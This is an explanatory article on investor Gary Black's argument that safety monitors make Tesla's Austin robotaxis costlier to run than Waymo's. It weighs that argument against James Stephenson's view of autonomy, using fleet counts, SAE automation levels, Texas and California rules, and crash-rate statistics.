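# Gary Black's argument that safety monitors break Tesla's Austin robotaxi economics

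## Who was riding in Tesla's Austin robotaxis by mid-2026?

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software and hailed through an app. Tesla, the American electric carmaker, opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. For the first seven months, customers shared the car with a safety monitor, who is paid to watch the driving and can stop the car or take over. In mid-2026 those monitors became the subject of a dispute. The investor Gary Black argued that a robotaxi with a monitor aboard would cost far more to run than a rival's robotaxi without one. James Stephenson had argued that a car is still autonomous if the person watching it never has to step in. Both arguments depend on who was in the Austin cars, which is hard to establish because Tesla does not publish fleet numbers.

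### Monitors, safety drivers and remote staff

How much a monitor can do depends on the seat. *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (Levin, 2026) explained that monitors sat in the front passenger seat in Austin but behind the wheel in Tesla's other early service, in the San Francisco Bay Area. A monitor behind the wheel is a safety driver, who can do whatever an ordinary driver can. A monitor in the passenger seat can do less. At the launch, Fortune (2025) found it unclear what influence the Austin monitors had over the car, or whether Tesla staff were at times driving it remotely. Hawkins, in *Tesla is finally doing unsupervised robotaxi rides*, later described a kill switch that stops the car.

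An intervention is any moment when a person stops, steers or otherwise overrides the software. Within a month of the Austin launch, a monitor had to intervene at a railroad crossing when the car drove towards an oncoming train, according to a rider's account in Fortune (2025).

Driving is supervised when a person in the car is responsible for watching it, and unsupervised when nobody in the car is. People elsewhere may still help an unsupervised car. In remote assistance, they respond to the software's requests or suggest a path while the software keeps driving; in teleoperation, they drive the car directly. Tesla has employees in Austin and the Bay Area who can do both, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. These employees remain after Tesla removes the monitor from the car, and The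 Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* adds that Tesla does not disclose how often they intervene or how many cars each of them covers. The number of unsupervised cars therefore doesn't show how much labour each car still needs.

The engineering society SAE publishes levels of driving automation. A Level 2 system requires human supervision, while a Level 4 system needs no human within set limits, such as a particular area. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* reported that Tesla itself certified its Texas cars as Level 4.

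In California, by contrast, Tesla's senior regulatory counsel, Casey Blaine, told the state's Public Utilities Commission in November 2025 that the software in the Bay Area cars was "not designed to operate without the presence and monitoring of a human driver", according to an email Bloomberg obtained through a public records request. The Bay Area service runs under a Transportation Charter-Party permit, which covers hired cars with human drivers. In June 2026, state officials told Bloomberg that Tesla had still not taken the steps needed to offer driverless rides there. Riders in Texas and California use the same app, though, and some counts of "Tesla robotaxis" include the Bay Area cars.

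### From the launch to the first empty front seats

The Austin service opened on 22 June 2025 with 10 or 12 cars and a flat fare of $4.20, Fortune (2025) reported that day. The cars were Model Y compact SUVs, and their software confined them to part of south Austin. S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* reports that invitations went largely to prominent online supporters of the company, and that the cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, with limits in bad weather. Tesla released no figures for the first day, but Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, posted a picture of the control room in which a screen showed 112 rides and 499 miles, or about 4.5 miles a ride.

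Tesla intended to use the monitors only briefly. On the July 2025 earnings call, chief executive Elon Musk predicted that the autonomous service would probably reach about half of all Americans by December. Elluswamy described the person in the driver's seat in new markets as a way to get started while Tesla waited for regulators. After that call, a year before Black made a similar argument, Fortune (2025) wrote that investors did not want another Uber and that the business model required Tesla to get the monitor out of the car.

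The fleet grew slowly. In October 2025 Musk forecast at least 500 cars in greater Austin by the end of the year, and in November he cut the figure to about 60. By December outside observers had found 32, according to Electrek. Most of what outsiders know about the fleet's size comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a website by Ethan McKanna, a Texas A&M engineering student who reverse-engineered the Tesla app to see which cars were available.

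The first public rides without a monitor came on 22 January 2026, seven months after the launch. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) described them as the first "actual" robotaxi rides in the city. Elluswamy wrote that "a few" unsupervised cars would run among the monitored ones and that their share would rise over time, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast who set out to find an unsupervised car, posted that it took him 58 robotaxis to get one.

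Some of the monitors had also moved to another vehicle. A rider's video from the first day showed cars following the unmonitored robotaxi. The Drive (2026) described these chase cars as carrying spotters, and Electrek also reported monitors in them. This is an ordinary safety precaution for a first trial, but it makes a ride more expensive than a monitor in the passenger seat would, because Tesla has to pay for both the spotters and a second car.

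More than half of Tesla's active robotaxis in Texas still carried a safety monitor in late April 2026, three months after the first ride without one. Robotaxi Tracker listed 165 active Tesla ride-hailing cars at the time. Of these, 107 were in the Bay Area, which left about 58 in Texas, where Tesla had by then opened small services in Dallas and Houston as well as Austin. At most 25 of the Texas cars had ever run unsupervised.

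### Were the monitors gone by June and July 2026?

At the start of June 2026, Tesla extended unsupervised rides from a limited part of Austin to the whole service area, as CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026) reported. Riders anywhere in the area could now get an unsupervised car, but they could still get a monitored one. Tesla North (2026), marking the service's first anniversary on 22 June, went further than Tesla's announcement and wrote that the company had removed front-seat monitors "entirely" earlier in the year.

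Three pieces of evidence count against Tesla North's version. For the early June article, a Bloomberg reporter tested the Austin service over several weeks and found a monitor in the front seat on three of ten rides. Bloomberg could not establish whether the wider service area meant that no car now had a monitor, and Tesla did not respond to its request for comment. Ten rides is a small sample, and some probably took place before the expansion, so this alone would not settle the matter.

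The tracker's figures from later in June are more useful because they come after the expansion. Electrek reported 31 Tesla cars active in the previous seven days: 16 in Austin, 7 in Dallas, 3 in Houston and 5 in the Bay Area. Only 14 of the 31 were running unsupervised. Electrek did not break those 14 down by city, but somewhere between 2 and 12 of the 16 active Austin cars still had a monitor. The number is 12 if all ten cars in Dallas and Houston ran without a monitor, and 2 if none of them did.

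The third piece of evidence, from August, is McKanna's finding that all 170 Austin rides logged over two weeks had run without a monitor, which Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) and The Next Web both relay. McKanna said Austin had "seemingly stopped supervised rides for a couple weeks now", and that cars the tracker had previously marked as supervised were now giving unsupervised rides. Counting back from about 20 August puts the end of monitored rides in early August, give or take a few days. This fits Tesla's second-quarter shareholder update, which in July listed Austin as "ramping unsupervised", according to Juurikas (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*.

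The tracker has weaknesses. It depends mainly on riders whose apps log their trips, so it misses cars that no such rider has used, and McKanna spent that summer as an intern on Tesla's own robotaxi team. Some of its sources had also lagged. A week before McKanna identified 54 unsupervised cars in Austin alone, the site listed 28 across six metropolitan areas. It may well have missed unsupervised cars in June too, so the monitored share may have been lower than its figures imply. The share is unlikely to have been zero, though, because a reporter rode in cars with monitors and McKanna, using the corrected data, still dated the change to August.

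Readers could mistake another circulating figure, about 20 cars, for the size of the Austin fleet. It comes from Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ fleet is actually shrinking, not growing, new data shows* (2026), published in late May, and is the number of active unsupervised cars in all three Texas cities: 14 in Austin and 3 each in Dallas and Houston. Tesla then had 34 active cars in total, 9 of them in the Bay Area, so about 5 Texas cars were running with a monitor. The unsupervised share in Texas had risen considerably since April, mostly because monitored cars had dropped out of the count, while hardly any new unsupervised cars had joined.

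In June and July 2026, some of Tesla's Austin robotaxis carried a safety monitor and others did not. Black's claim about the cost of a monitor therefore described some of the cars when he made it. For the rest, it described what the service would cost if Tesla had to put a monitor back in the car.

Over the service's whole history, most paid miles had been driven with someone aboard to supervise. Tesla reported roughly 2.4 million paid miles, meaning miles with a paying rider in the car, up to the end of June 2026. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that Elluswamy put the unsupervised total at more than 380,000 miles on the July earnings call, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) quotes him as saying that these miles came from six cities in two states. The unsupervised total covers three more weeks and may include miles without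 a rider, so it amounts to about a sixth of the paid mileage at most. Much of the rest was driven in the Bay Area, where every car had a safety driver.

### How the fleet compared with Waymo's

Black compared Tesla with Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's cars carry paying riders with no monitor aboard. An official comparison first became possible on 28 May 2026, when new Texas rules took effect and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles put its list of registered automated vehicles online. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) found 42 Tesla vehicles on the list and 577 from Waymo. Avride, a smaller competitor, had 317. Within two weeks, Tesla's number had risen to 59 and Waymo's to more than 600.

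Black's figures came two months later. Benzinga's *Tesla Trailing Alphabet's Waymo on Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors, Says Gary Black* (2026) gives them as an estimated 40 vehicles and about 4,000 rides a week for Tesla, compared with about 3,500 vehicles and roughly 500,000 paid rides for Waymo. The 42 and the 40 measure different things, even though they are close.

| Date (2026) | Tesla | Waymo | What the count includes |
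|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May, state list, from Bloomberg Law | 42 | 577 | Vehicles registered in Texas, whether or not they were in use or carried a monitor |
| Late May, tracker, from Electrek | 34 active, 20 of them unsupervised | – | Cars seen in the last seven days in three Texas cities and the Bay Area |
| 9 June, state list, from Insurance Journal | 59 | More than 600 | As on 28 May |
| June, tracker, from Electrek | 31 active, 14 of them unsupervised | – | As in late May |
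| 24 July, Black's figures, from Benzinga | About 40 | About 3,500 | Cars without onboard safety staff, in all cities |

The state list sets an upper limit on how many cars either company could run in Texas without a human driver. It doesn't measure daily use, and Tesla had only about 26 cars active in the state in June, well below the number it had registered. The list also covers all of Texas, so Waymo's Austin fleet, about 200 cars around the turn of the year, is a fairer comparison with Tesla's 16. Black excluded monitored cars but counted every city, including Miami, Orlando and Tampa, where Tesla had just begun unsupervised rides by July. His figure of 40 is an estimate, and the tracker's later corrections suggest the true number may have been higher.

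The ride count is harder to check, and Benzinga does not say whether the 4,000 includes rides with a monitor, but it is at least the right order of magnitude. Unsupervised driving had been open to the public for 26 weeks when Elluswamy gave the total of 380,000 miles, an average of about 14,600 miles a week. If rides averaged four and a half miles, as they did on launch day, that would be about 3,200 rides a week, and recent weeks were presumably busier than average.

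If Black's numbers are right, each Tesla gave about 100 rides a week and each Waymo about 143, or roughly 14 and 20 a day. Waymo's lead in rides per car was far smaller than its lead in fleet size, which was almost ninety to one.

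## What did Gary Black and James Stephenson each argue?

Benzinga reported the exchange on 30 June 2026, just over a year after the Austin service opened and about five weeks before Tesla stopped running monitored rides there. Black answered Stephenson's claim about autonomy with an objection about cost. He kept making related points through July, drawing on Tesla's second-quarter results after they came out that month.

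### The two men

Black is the managing partner of The Future Fund, an investment firm, and most of his posts about Tesla concern whether its prospects justify its share price. Besides his complaints about self-driving, he has repeatedly criticised the company for its lack of marketing, as Shaikh (2026) notes in *Gary Black Thinks Waymo's Ojai, Ioniq 5 Robotaxis Can Compete With Tesla*.

Stephenson has defended Tesla's accounts since at least 2022, when he appeared in a video that Teslarati summarised in *MyTeslaWeekend & James Stephenson debunk a lot of nonsense surrounding Tesla*. Some critics had called it fraud when Tesla's overhead costs fell sharply in early 2022. Stephenson said Tesla had been recording an expense as Musk progressed towards the targets in his pay award, and had almost nothing left to record by the end of 2021. He also rejected the idea that Tesla's income from regulatory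 credits was taxpayers' money, saying it came from other carmakers that had built too few electric cars to comply with the law.

### Black's argument about the wage

Black's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A safety monitor is a person whom Tesla hires.
2. Tesla pays that person for every hour the monitored car is in service.
3. Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, carry riders without a hired person in the car, so they do not pay this wage.
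4. Therefore Tesla's operating costs are far higher than theirs.

Operating costs are what a company spends to run the car, including labour, energy, cleaning, repair and insurance, but not the price of the car itself.

Monitors' wages are a particular problem because the total grows with the fleet. Tesla can develop one version of its driving software and install it in a thousand cars, but a thousand monitored cars need at least a thousand monitors, and more if the cars run for longer than one shift. Tesla also has to pay the monitors while their cars wait for customers.

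Black had discussed operating leverage a month earlier, when he was writing about Uber. Benzinga reported in May 2026 that after Tesla's supporters dismissed Uber as just an "app", Black accused them of not understanding the "concepts of brand and operational leverage". A company has operating leverage when most of its costs are fixed, so each extra ride adds more to revenue than to cost. Black expected Uber to benefit from this once it could offer unsupervised rides around the world at about Waymo's cost and with waits of two or three minutes. A robotaxi company that employs a monitor in every car has much less operating leverage, because each extra car adds another wage.

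Black's conclusion doesn't quite follow from his premises, though. They establish that Tesla pays for monitors and its rivals don't, but the comparison also depends on the companies' other costs. If Tesla spent much less than Waymo on repairs, cleaning or remote assistance, those savings would offset some of the monitors' wages. To conclude that Tesla's costs are "far higher", Black has to assume that the wage is large for each mile driven and that Tesla's other costs aren't lower by a similar amount. The first assumption is easy to believe, because a monitor's working day is about as long as a taxi driver's, but the second is less obvious.

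Tesla's supporters have their own cost argument, based on the price of the car. In March 2026, X user Randy Kirk asked Black how a $65,000 Waymo could compete with a $16,000 Tesla backed by the company's own charging and service network. The $16,000 is presumably a guess at what it costs to build a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, since Shaikh gives the car's price as $30,000. Black answered that Waymo would compete in the "same way they compete now with a $150K vehicle", through better marketing and better execution.

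Black had already estimated that Waymo's new Ojai minivan cost about $75,000 delivered, compared with $150,000 to $200,000 for the Jaguar Waymo was already using. The Ojai has 42% fewer sensors, which is one reason to expect it to be cheaper. Waymo was also moving to a version of Hyundai's Ioniq 5 that Black put at a little over $50,000. He knew that Tesla's cars were cheaper and that Waymo was narrowing the gap, and he did not think the difference would decide the contest. A company buys a car once and spreads the price over years of driving, but it pays a monitor for every hour on the road, so a cheap car with a monitor can end up costing more than an expensive car without one.

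### Stephenson's argument about the driving

Stephenson's argument is about what the software does, and cost plays no part in it:

1. A safety driver is in the car to override the software if it makes a mistake.
2. Suppose the safety driver never intervenes.
3. Then the software has done all the driving.
4. A car is autonomous if its software does all the driving.
5. Therefore the car is autonomous, even though a safety driver is in it.

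Stephenson defines autonomy by performance, so a safety monitor in the car makes no difference unless the monitor intervenes. Similarly, swimmers who never need rescuing have swum without help, even though a lifeguard was on duty. Black can accept that the software did the driving if nobody overrode it, and still dispute this definition of autonomy.

Stephenson's argument also depends heavily on how long a period "never" covers. If a safety driver doesn't touch the controls on a single trip, the software was autonomous, in Stephenson's sense, on that trip. Calling the car autonomous in general would require a long record without interventions and reason to expect it to continue. Austin's monitors did sometimes intervene, as at the railroad crossing, so the argument applies to particular cars or stretches of driving, not the whole service.

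### Where they disagree

Black's and Stephenson's claims are compatible. If a Tesla carried riders around Austin for ten hours and its monitor never had to step in, Stephenson would be right that the software did all the driving, and Black would be right that Tesla owed the monitor ten hours' pay. Even if the software never made a mistake, Tesla would save nothing on monitors until it took them out of the cars.

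Some of the confusion comes from Black treating "supervised" as the opposite of "autonomous". He is right that a car with a monitor is supervised, but in Stephenson's sense of "autonomous" it can be both, just as a learner can drive a whole route without mistakes while an instructor supervises. Stephenson's definition doesn't answer Black's point about the cost of monitors, though that cost isn't evidence of how well the cars drive.

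Black and Stephenson still disagree about how much weight an investor should give a clean record that Tesla achieved with monitors aboard. If Stephenson is right that the monitors have nothing to do, Tesla should soon be able to manage without them, and the extra cost will be temporary. Black wants to see the monitor gone before he gives Tesla credit for autonomy.

He had set out that condition in late 2025, in a reply to Musk's prediction that unsupervised driving would bring a "major valuation change". According to Stocktwits' *Gary Black Pushes Back On Musk’s Autonomy Hype*, Black wrote that Tesla "needs to remove safety drivers from robotaxis" to show that it had solved unsupervised driving with 99.999% efficacy. He defined this as one critical disengagement (roughly, an intervention that safety requires) per 10,000 miles. But one failure in 10,000 miles is a success rate of 99.99%, and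 99.999% would allow only one in 100,000.

Black and Stephenson disagree less about interventions than their exchange suggests. Both judge the software partly by how rarely a person has to step in. Black's threshold is more lenient, because he allows an occasional failure and Stephenson's example allows none. Black is stricter only in that he also wants the monitor out of the car.

That is a sensible request from an investor. Removing the monitor is stronger evidence of Tesla's confidence than a forecast, because Tesla then accepts the consequences of the software's mistakes with nobody aboard to correct them. Keeping a monitor is weaker evidence that Tesla lacks confidence, because it may have other reasons to do so, such as the wait for regulators that Elluswamy had mentioned.

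### Did Black change his mind?

Black was more favourable to Tesla a year before the exchange. In June 2025, the month of the Austin launch, he said Tesla had a major advantage over its rivals. But in March 2025, before Tesla had a robotaxi service, he was already calling autonomy "table stakes", meaning something every competitor would need just to take part. Benzinga's *Google's Waymo Leads Robotaxi Race With 2 Millon Paid Rides* reported that remark and his observation that many investors thought Waymo was "way ahead".

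He also wrote that month that "Investors need to stop focusing on Tesla vs. Waymo efficacy", meaning which company's cars drove better, in a reply reported in Benzinga's *Gary Black Weighs In On Tesla Vs Waymo Debate*. Waymo had recently raised money at a valuation of $45 billion. Tesla was worth many times that, and Black explained that investors expected it to expand much further and more profitably.

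By the end of the year Black was less willing to assume that Tesla's self-driving worked. He told Musk that "saying it doesn't make it so" in the same post that set out the 10,000-mile test. After the first unmonitored rides in January 2026, he began applying the test to the fleet. In a post that Stocktwits' *Tesla Won’t Be The Only One To Crack Unsupervised Autonomy* reported, he pointed out that only eight of roughly 400 Tesla robotaxis, or about 2%, were running without monitors. Musk was then promising that unsupervised driving could reach 25% to 50% of the United States by the end of 2026. The excitement reminded Black of 2020 and 2021, when some investors believed that Tesla's deliveries would reach 20 million vehicles.

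Black's reasons for caring about the monitor varied from post to post. On 1 March 2026 he wrote that "a robotaxi that arrives with a safety monitor is by definition supervised", and Shaikh reports that he was appealing to how consumers see it. That is slightly odd, since what is true by definition doesn't depend on what consumers think. But the appeal to consumers adds a commercial point missing from the wage argument. Someone who orders a driverless taxi and finds a stranger in the front seat may not feel they got one, however well the car drives.

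Black's argument at the end of June was about cost. On 21 July he turned to what investors should count, dismissing a milestone for the Cybercab fleet as irrelevant without autonomy. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver could not take over in the usual way. That makes his objection stronger for the Cybercab than for the Model Y, which Tesla can still operate with someone behind the wheel.

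Two days later, Tesla's shares fell 14.5%, to $319.69, after the company published its second-quarter results. On the earnings call, chief financial officer Vaibhav Taneja said Tesla would keep working through problems with a "smaller fleet in a controlled manner" before expanding in earnest, and Musk said safety would limit the pace. Black thought investors "took to heart management's caution about not scaling up", Benzinga reported on 24 July. He may be right, but shares can fall after results for many reasons.

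In the same report, Black said that investors who judged Tesla by its number of autonomous vehicles or cities were "deluding themselves", because the monitors made the driving supervised. He also counted vehicles when he compared Tesla with Waymo, so he seems to have objected only to including the cars with monitors.

Black's opinion of Tesla's robotaxi business clearly worsened between June 2025 and July 2026. His test stayed much the same from late 2025 onwards. He gave Tesla credit only for cars with nobody aboard to watch the driving. June 2025 fits this pattern less well, because the first Austin cars all had monitors, yet he was telling investors to look past the quality of the driving. Even then, he was judging Tesla by whether it could expand profitably. A year later he asked much the same question but was less favourable, because a monitor in every car makes expansion more expensive.

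Black also doubted that Tesla would win as much of the market as its enthusiasts expected. At the end of August, when Austin's monitored rides had apparently already stopped, Benzinga quoted him on why Wall Street analysts had lower price targets for Tesla than the enthusiasts did. The analysts, he said, "assume a far more realistic TSLA market share" of unsupervised ride-hailing. This goes back to his March 2025 remark about table stakes. If several companies can run cars without monitors, Tesla needs to do the same to compete, but it will still have to win customers from the others.

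## Is a car autonomous if its safety driver never intervenes?

Engineers and regulators mostly classify a car by what its maker designed it to do, whereas Stephenson judged it by whether anyone had to override the software. By their standard, he is right that a car with a safety driver can still count as automated, but his reason is wrong because a lack of interventions doesn't make a car automated.

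### How SAE assigns a level

SAE's standard J3016 divides the work of driving between the software and the person. The driving task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens there. When the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle, someone or something has to take over or bring the car to a safe stop, which SAE calls the fallback. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and supervises. At Level 4, the software performs the whole driving task and the fallback, and nobody is expected to respond to a request to take over.

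SAE International's *J3016* (2018) says levels are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer chooses the level based on what it knows about the design and testing, because SAE considers it impossible to write a complete set of tests that would determine the level. The same passage describes a case almost identical to Stephenson's. If a manufacturer is developing a system for Level 4, it is incorrect to call the test car Level 2 "simply because on-road testing requires a test driver to supervise". SAE's 2020 guidance on road-testing prototypes likewise treats cars with a test driver aboard as Level 3 to 5.

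Tesla could therefore certify its Texas cars as Level 4 while monitors were still riding in them. SAE's rule is more permissive than Stephenson's argument requires, since a Level 4 test car would stay at Level 4 even if its safety driver intervened every day.

The same rule works against him when the maker has designed the car for a supervising driver. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the 2021 text of the standard, defines a person's role by what the design expects of them, whatever they do. Drivers who stop watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, for example, are still the drivers. Likewise, a Level 2 car would still be Level 2 if someone crossed Texas in it without once correcting the software. Tesla's Bay Area robotaxis seem to be in this position, because Tesla told California regulators that it had not designed their software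 to work without a human driver. Even if an Austin car and a Bay Area car both finished a day without an intervention, only the Austin car would be Level 4.

An automation level also doesn't indicate how well the system drives. *(Obsolete article) Automation Levels for Vehicle Testing* (2021), a blog post about Tesla's testing of its driver-assistance software, objected that a Level 4 vehicle could be a true self-driving car or a prototype that "can barely stay on the road" without a human driver's help. Black could fully accept Tesla's Level 4 certification and still doubt that the cars were ready to carry people on their own.

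SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it leaves unclear whether a car depends on outside help, as Tesla's may on its remote staff. SAE classes a system that sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback as Level 3. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argued that five interventions by teleoperators put Tesla's Level 4 claim in question. If the car needed a teleoperator to reach safety, Level 4 was the wrong label, but if it had already stopped safely and the teleoperator only got it moving again, the software had performed the fallback.

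### How Texas and California treat a person aboard

Texas used to define an automated driving system as one that drives "without any intervention or supervision by a human operator". That wording would have supported Black's argument, but the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, deleted it. The definition now depends on whether the system is capable of driving at Level 3, 4 or 5, as defined in J3016. While the system is engaged, it legally counts as the vehicle's operator, whether or not a person is inside.

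Having a safety driver or monitor in the car still affects what permission the company needs. Since 28 May 2026, a company has needed state authorisation to carry passengers commercially "without a human driver". The law defines a human driver as someone in the vehicle who controls all or part of the driving task, which includes monitoring the road. A safety driver behind the wheel probably qualifies. It is debatable whether an Austin monitor in the passenger seat does, because watching the road may not count as controlling part of the driving. If it does count, Tesla needed authorisation only for the cars without monitors.

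This part of the law also complicates Stephenson's argument. He infers that the software did all the driving because the monitor never intervened. But if watching the road is part of driving, an attentive monitor does some of the driving even without touching the controls. Stephenson's best answer is that the software was watching the road too, so the monitor only duplicated its work.

Texas doesn't test the cars before authorising them. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the applicant acknowledges in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law and can reach a safe stop if the system fails. The authorisation is free and doesn't expire. Dallas asked the state to require each applicant's crash history as well, but TxDMV replied in *Adoption of New Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) that the law did not allow it to.

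California is stricter, but its DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also provides that the presence of a person who monitors the car and handles the fallback "shall not affect" whether it is an autonomous test vehicle. The definition covers cars that can drive at Levels 3 to 5 and cars whose makers are aiming for those levels. The state can look beyond the maker's word to demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage.

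In California, the person does affect which permit a company needs, because one testing permit requires a test driver in the driver's seat and another allows the seat to be empty. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies for commercial deployment. For cars and other light vehicles, it must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, and it cannot charge passengers for rides in a test vehicle. Tesla's original Austin service would have broken two of these rules, because it charged fares and its monitors sat in the passenger seat.

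Both states' rules therefore support Stephenson on classification. They also give Black some support, because they require separate permission to remove the safety driver.

### What a record without incidents can show

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how much a clean record like the one in Stephenson's example proves. If an event never happens in n miles, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n per mile.

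The derivation assumes that the chance of an incident is p on every mile and that one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without an incident is then (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. A higher p makes a clean record less likely, and the upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of one falls to 5%. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so p is about 3/n.

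By this standard, a single ride of four and a half miles without an intervention rules out only a rate worse than one intervention every mile and a half, so an impressed rider has learned almost nothing about how often the software fails.

Tesla's best-known clean record is much longer. On the earnings call of 22 July 2026, Elluswamy claimed "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 unsupervised miles. By the rule of three, that record rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates worse than about one incident per 127,000 miles. The true rate could be far better, but 380,000 miles is too few to show it. A common estimate for human drivers is one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. Ruling out a rate worse than that would take 1.5 million miles without an incident, about four times what Tesla had. A fleet with one notable incident per 500,000 miles would have a 47% chance of reaching 380,000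 miles without any. At one per 229,000 miles, Tesla's own figure for minor collisions by an average driver, it would still have a 19% chance.

The calculation also assumes that all the miles were alike, which they weren't. Compton reported that Tesla operated in six cities and had opened two of them, Orlando and Tampa, the day before the call, so we can learn almost nothing about those two from the clean record. Elluswamy then cited the record as evidence that a car can drive safely with cameras alone, but 380,000 miles are too few to settle that.

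A bigger problem is that Tesla gets to define "notable", as the columnist Liam Denning pointed out in a passage quoted in *More On Robotaxis* (2026). There were evidently some crashes, because Elluswamy added that any reports had been of others hitting Tesla's stationary cars. "Notable" could also leave out near misses, illegal manoeuvres, a car stalled in traffic, or a remote employee taking over just in time. Two days before the call, Electrek (2026) described four newly published Tesla crash reports and attributed two of the crashes to the other party. In one of those two, a truck stopped abruptly and then reversed into the Tesla. If either of the remaining two crashes involved an unsupervised car, Elluswamy's description was incomplete.

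The limit of one per 127,000 miles therefore applies only to events Tesla counts as notable. It can be compared with a human crash rate only if both include the same kinds of event, and a narrower definition makes a clean record easier to achieve.

Black's test looks easy to pass by comparison. He wanted no more than one critical disengagement per 10,000 miles, and 30,000 miles without one would be enough to meet that standard. His figure of 99.999%, taken literally, would require 300,000. Tesla's 380,000 miles without a notable incident exceed both distances, but they don't show that the cars passed, because a critical disengagement can prevent an incident. When no safety monitor is in the car, a person can only disengage the software remotely, and Tesla doesn't disclose how often that happens.

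Even Waymo has driven too few miles for a clear comparison with human drivers on fatal crashes. American drivers cover about 80 million miles for every death, according to Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher quoted in *More On Robotaxis*. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive 240 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than they are. Waymo had driven 220 million by March 2026. Its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven 127 million, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University estimates that clear comparisons will need about 2 billion miles. Tesla's unsupervised miles totaled less than 0.2% of Waymo's.

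### The crashes with monitors aboard

Tesla's monitored cars had driven further than the unsupervised ones, and they had been involved in safety incidents. An order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Handing control to a person at the last second doesn't necessarily take a crash out of the data. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), an NHTSA presentation, included any crash in which the system had been engaged during the previous 30 seconds.

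Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin by mid-February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). By March the total was 17. EVWire calculated that the 17 crashes happened at an average speed of 5.9 miles per hour and noted that none had caused a major injury. However, Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, wrote that Tesla had first filed a July 2025 crash as property damage only and later updated the report to add that someone had gone to hospital.

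For months, outsiders could not tell who had caused the crashes because Tesla withheld every description as confidential business information. No other company reporting automated-driving crashes did that. Tesla released the descriptions in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the software was not at fault in most of them. In several crashes, another vehicle had run into a stopped Tesla.

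Other crashes are harder to excuse. One car hit a fixed object at 17 miles per hour while driving straight, and at least two clipped other vehicles with their mirrors. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* describes two crashes in which a person was driving remotely after the monitor asked for help. One teleoperator drove up a kerb into a metal fence. The other, in January 2026, scraped a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour.

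The count may be incomplete. In October 2025 the regulator opened an audit, announced in NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), because Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. The audit covers all of Tesla's reports under the order, so it doesn't show that any robotaxi crash is missing from the count.

The mileage is less certain than the number of crashes. Gioino started from about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November 2025 and used an estimate of 800,000 by mid-January. Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles is one per 57,000. *More On Robotaxis* quotes another calculation, which used nine crashes between July and November and roughly 500,000 miles, or one per 55,000. The similar rates don't confirm each other, because the second calculation's 500,000 miles differs from Gioino's 700,000 for nearly the same period. With 700,000 miles, nine crashes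 would be one per 78,000.

Paid miles are also an imperfect measure of how much the cars drive. They leave out miles driven without a passenger, when a car can still crash, so they make the crash rate look too high. But Tesla's paid totals have included the Bay Area. If the 700,000 miles did too, the Austin cars had driven less than Gioino assumed, and their crash rate was higher.

Chance can't explain the whole gap between these rates and human ones. If crashes occur independently, 14 crashes in 800,000 miles are compatible with a true rate between about one per 34,000 miles and one per 105,000. Even one crash per 105,000 miles is well above the human rates. The dispute is over which human rate to use for comparison.

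| Human baseline | Miles per crash | Tesla's crash rate as a multiple, at one per 57,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate that includes unreported crashes, from *More On Robotaxis* | 200,000 | 3.5 |
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions, from Gioino | 229,000 | 4 |
| Taxi drivers, if they crash a third less often than Tesla's average driver | 344,000 | 6 |
| Police-reported crashes, from *More On Robotaxis* | 500,000 | 9 |

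The ninefold figure is too high because Tesla has to report contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police, such as backing into something at one or two miles per hour. *More On Robotaxis* judges that three of the first nine crashes were of this kind. Removing them leaves six crashes in 500,000 miles, which is about six times the police-reported rate for human drivers.

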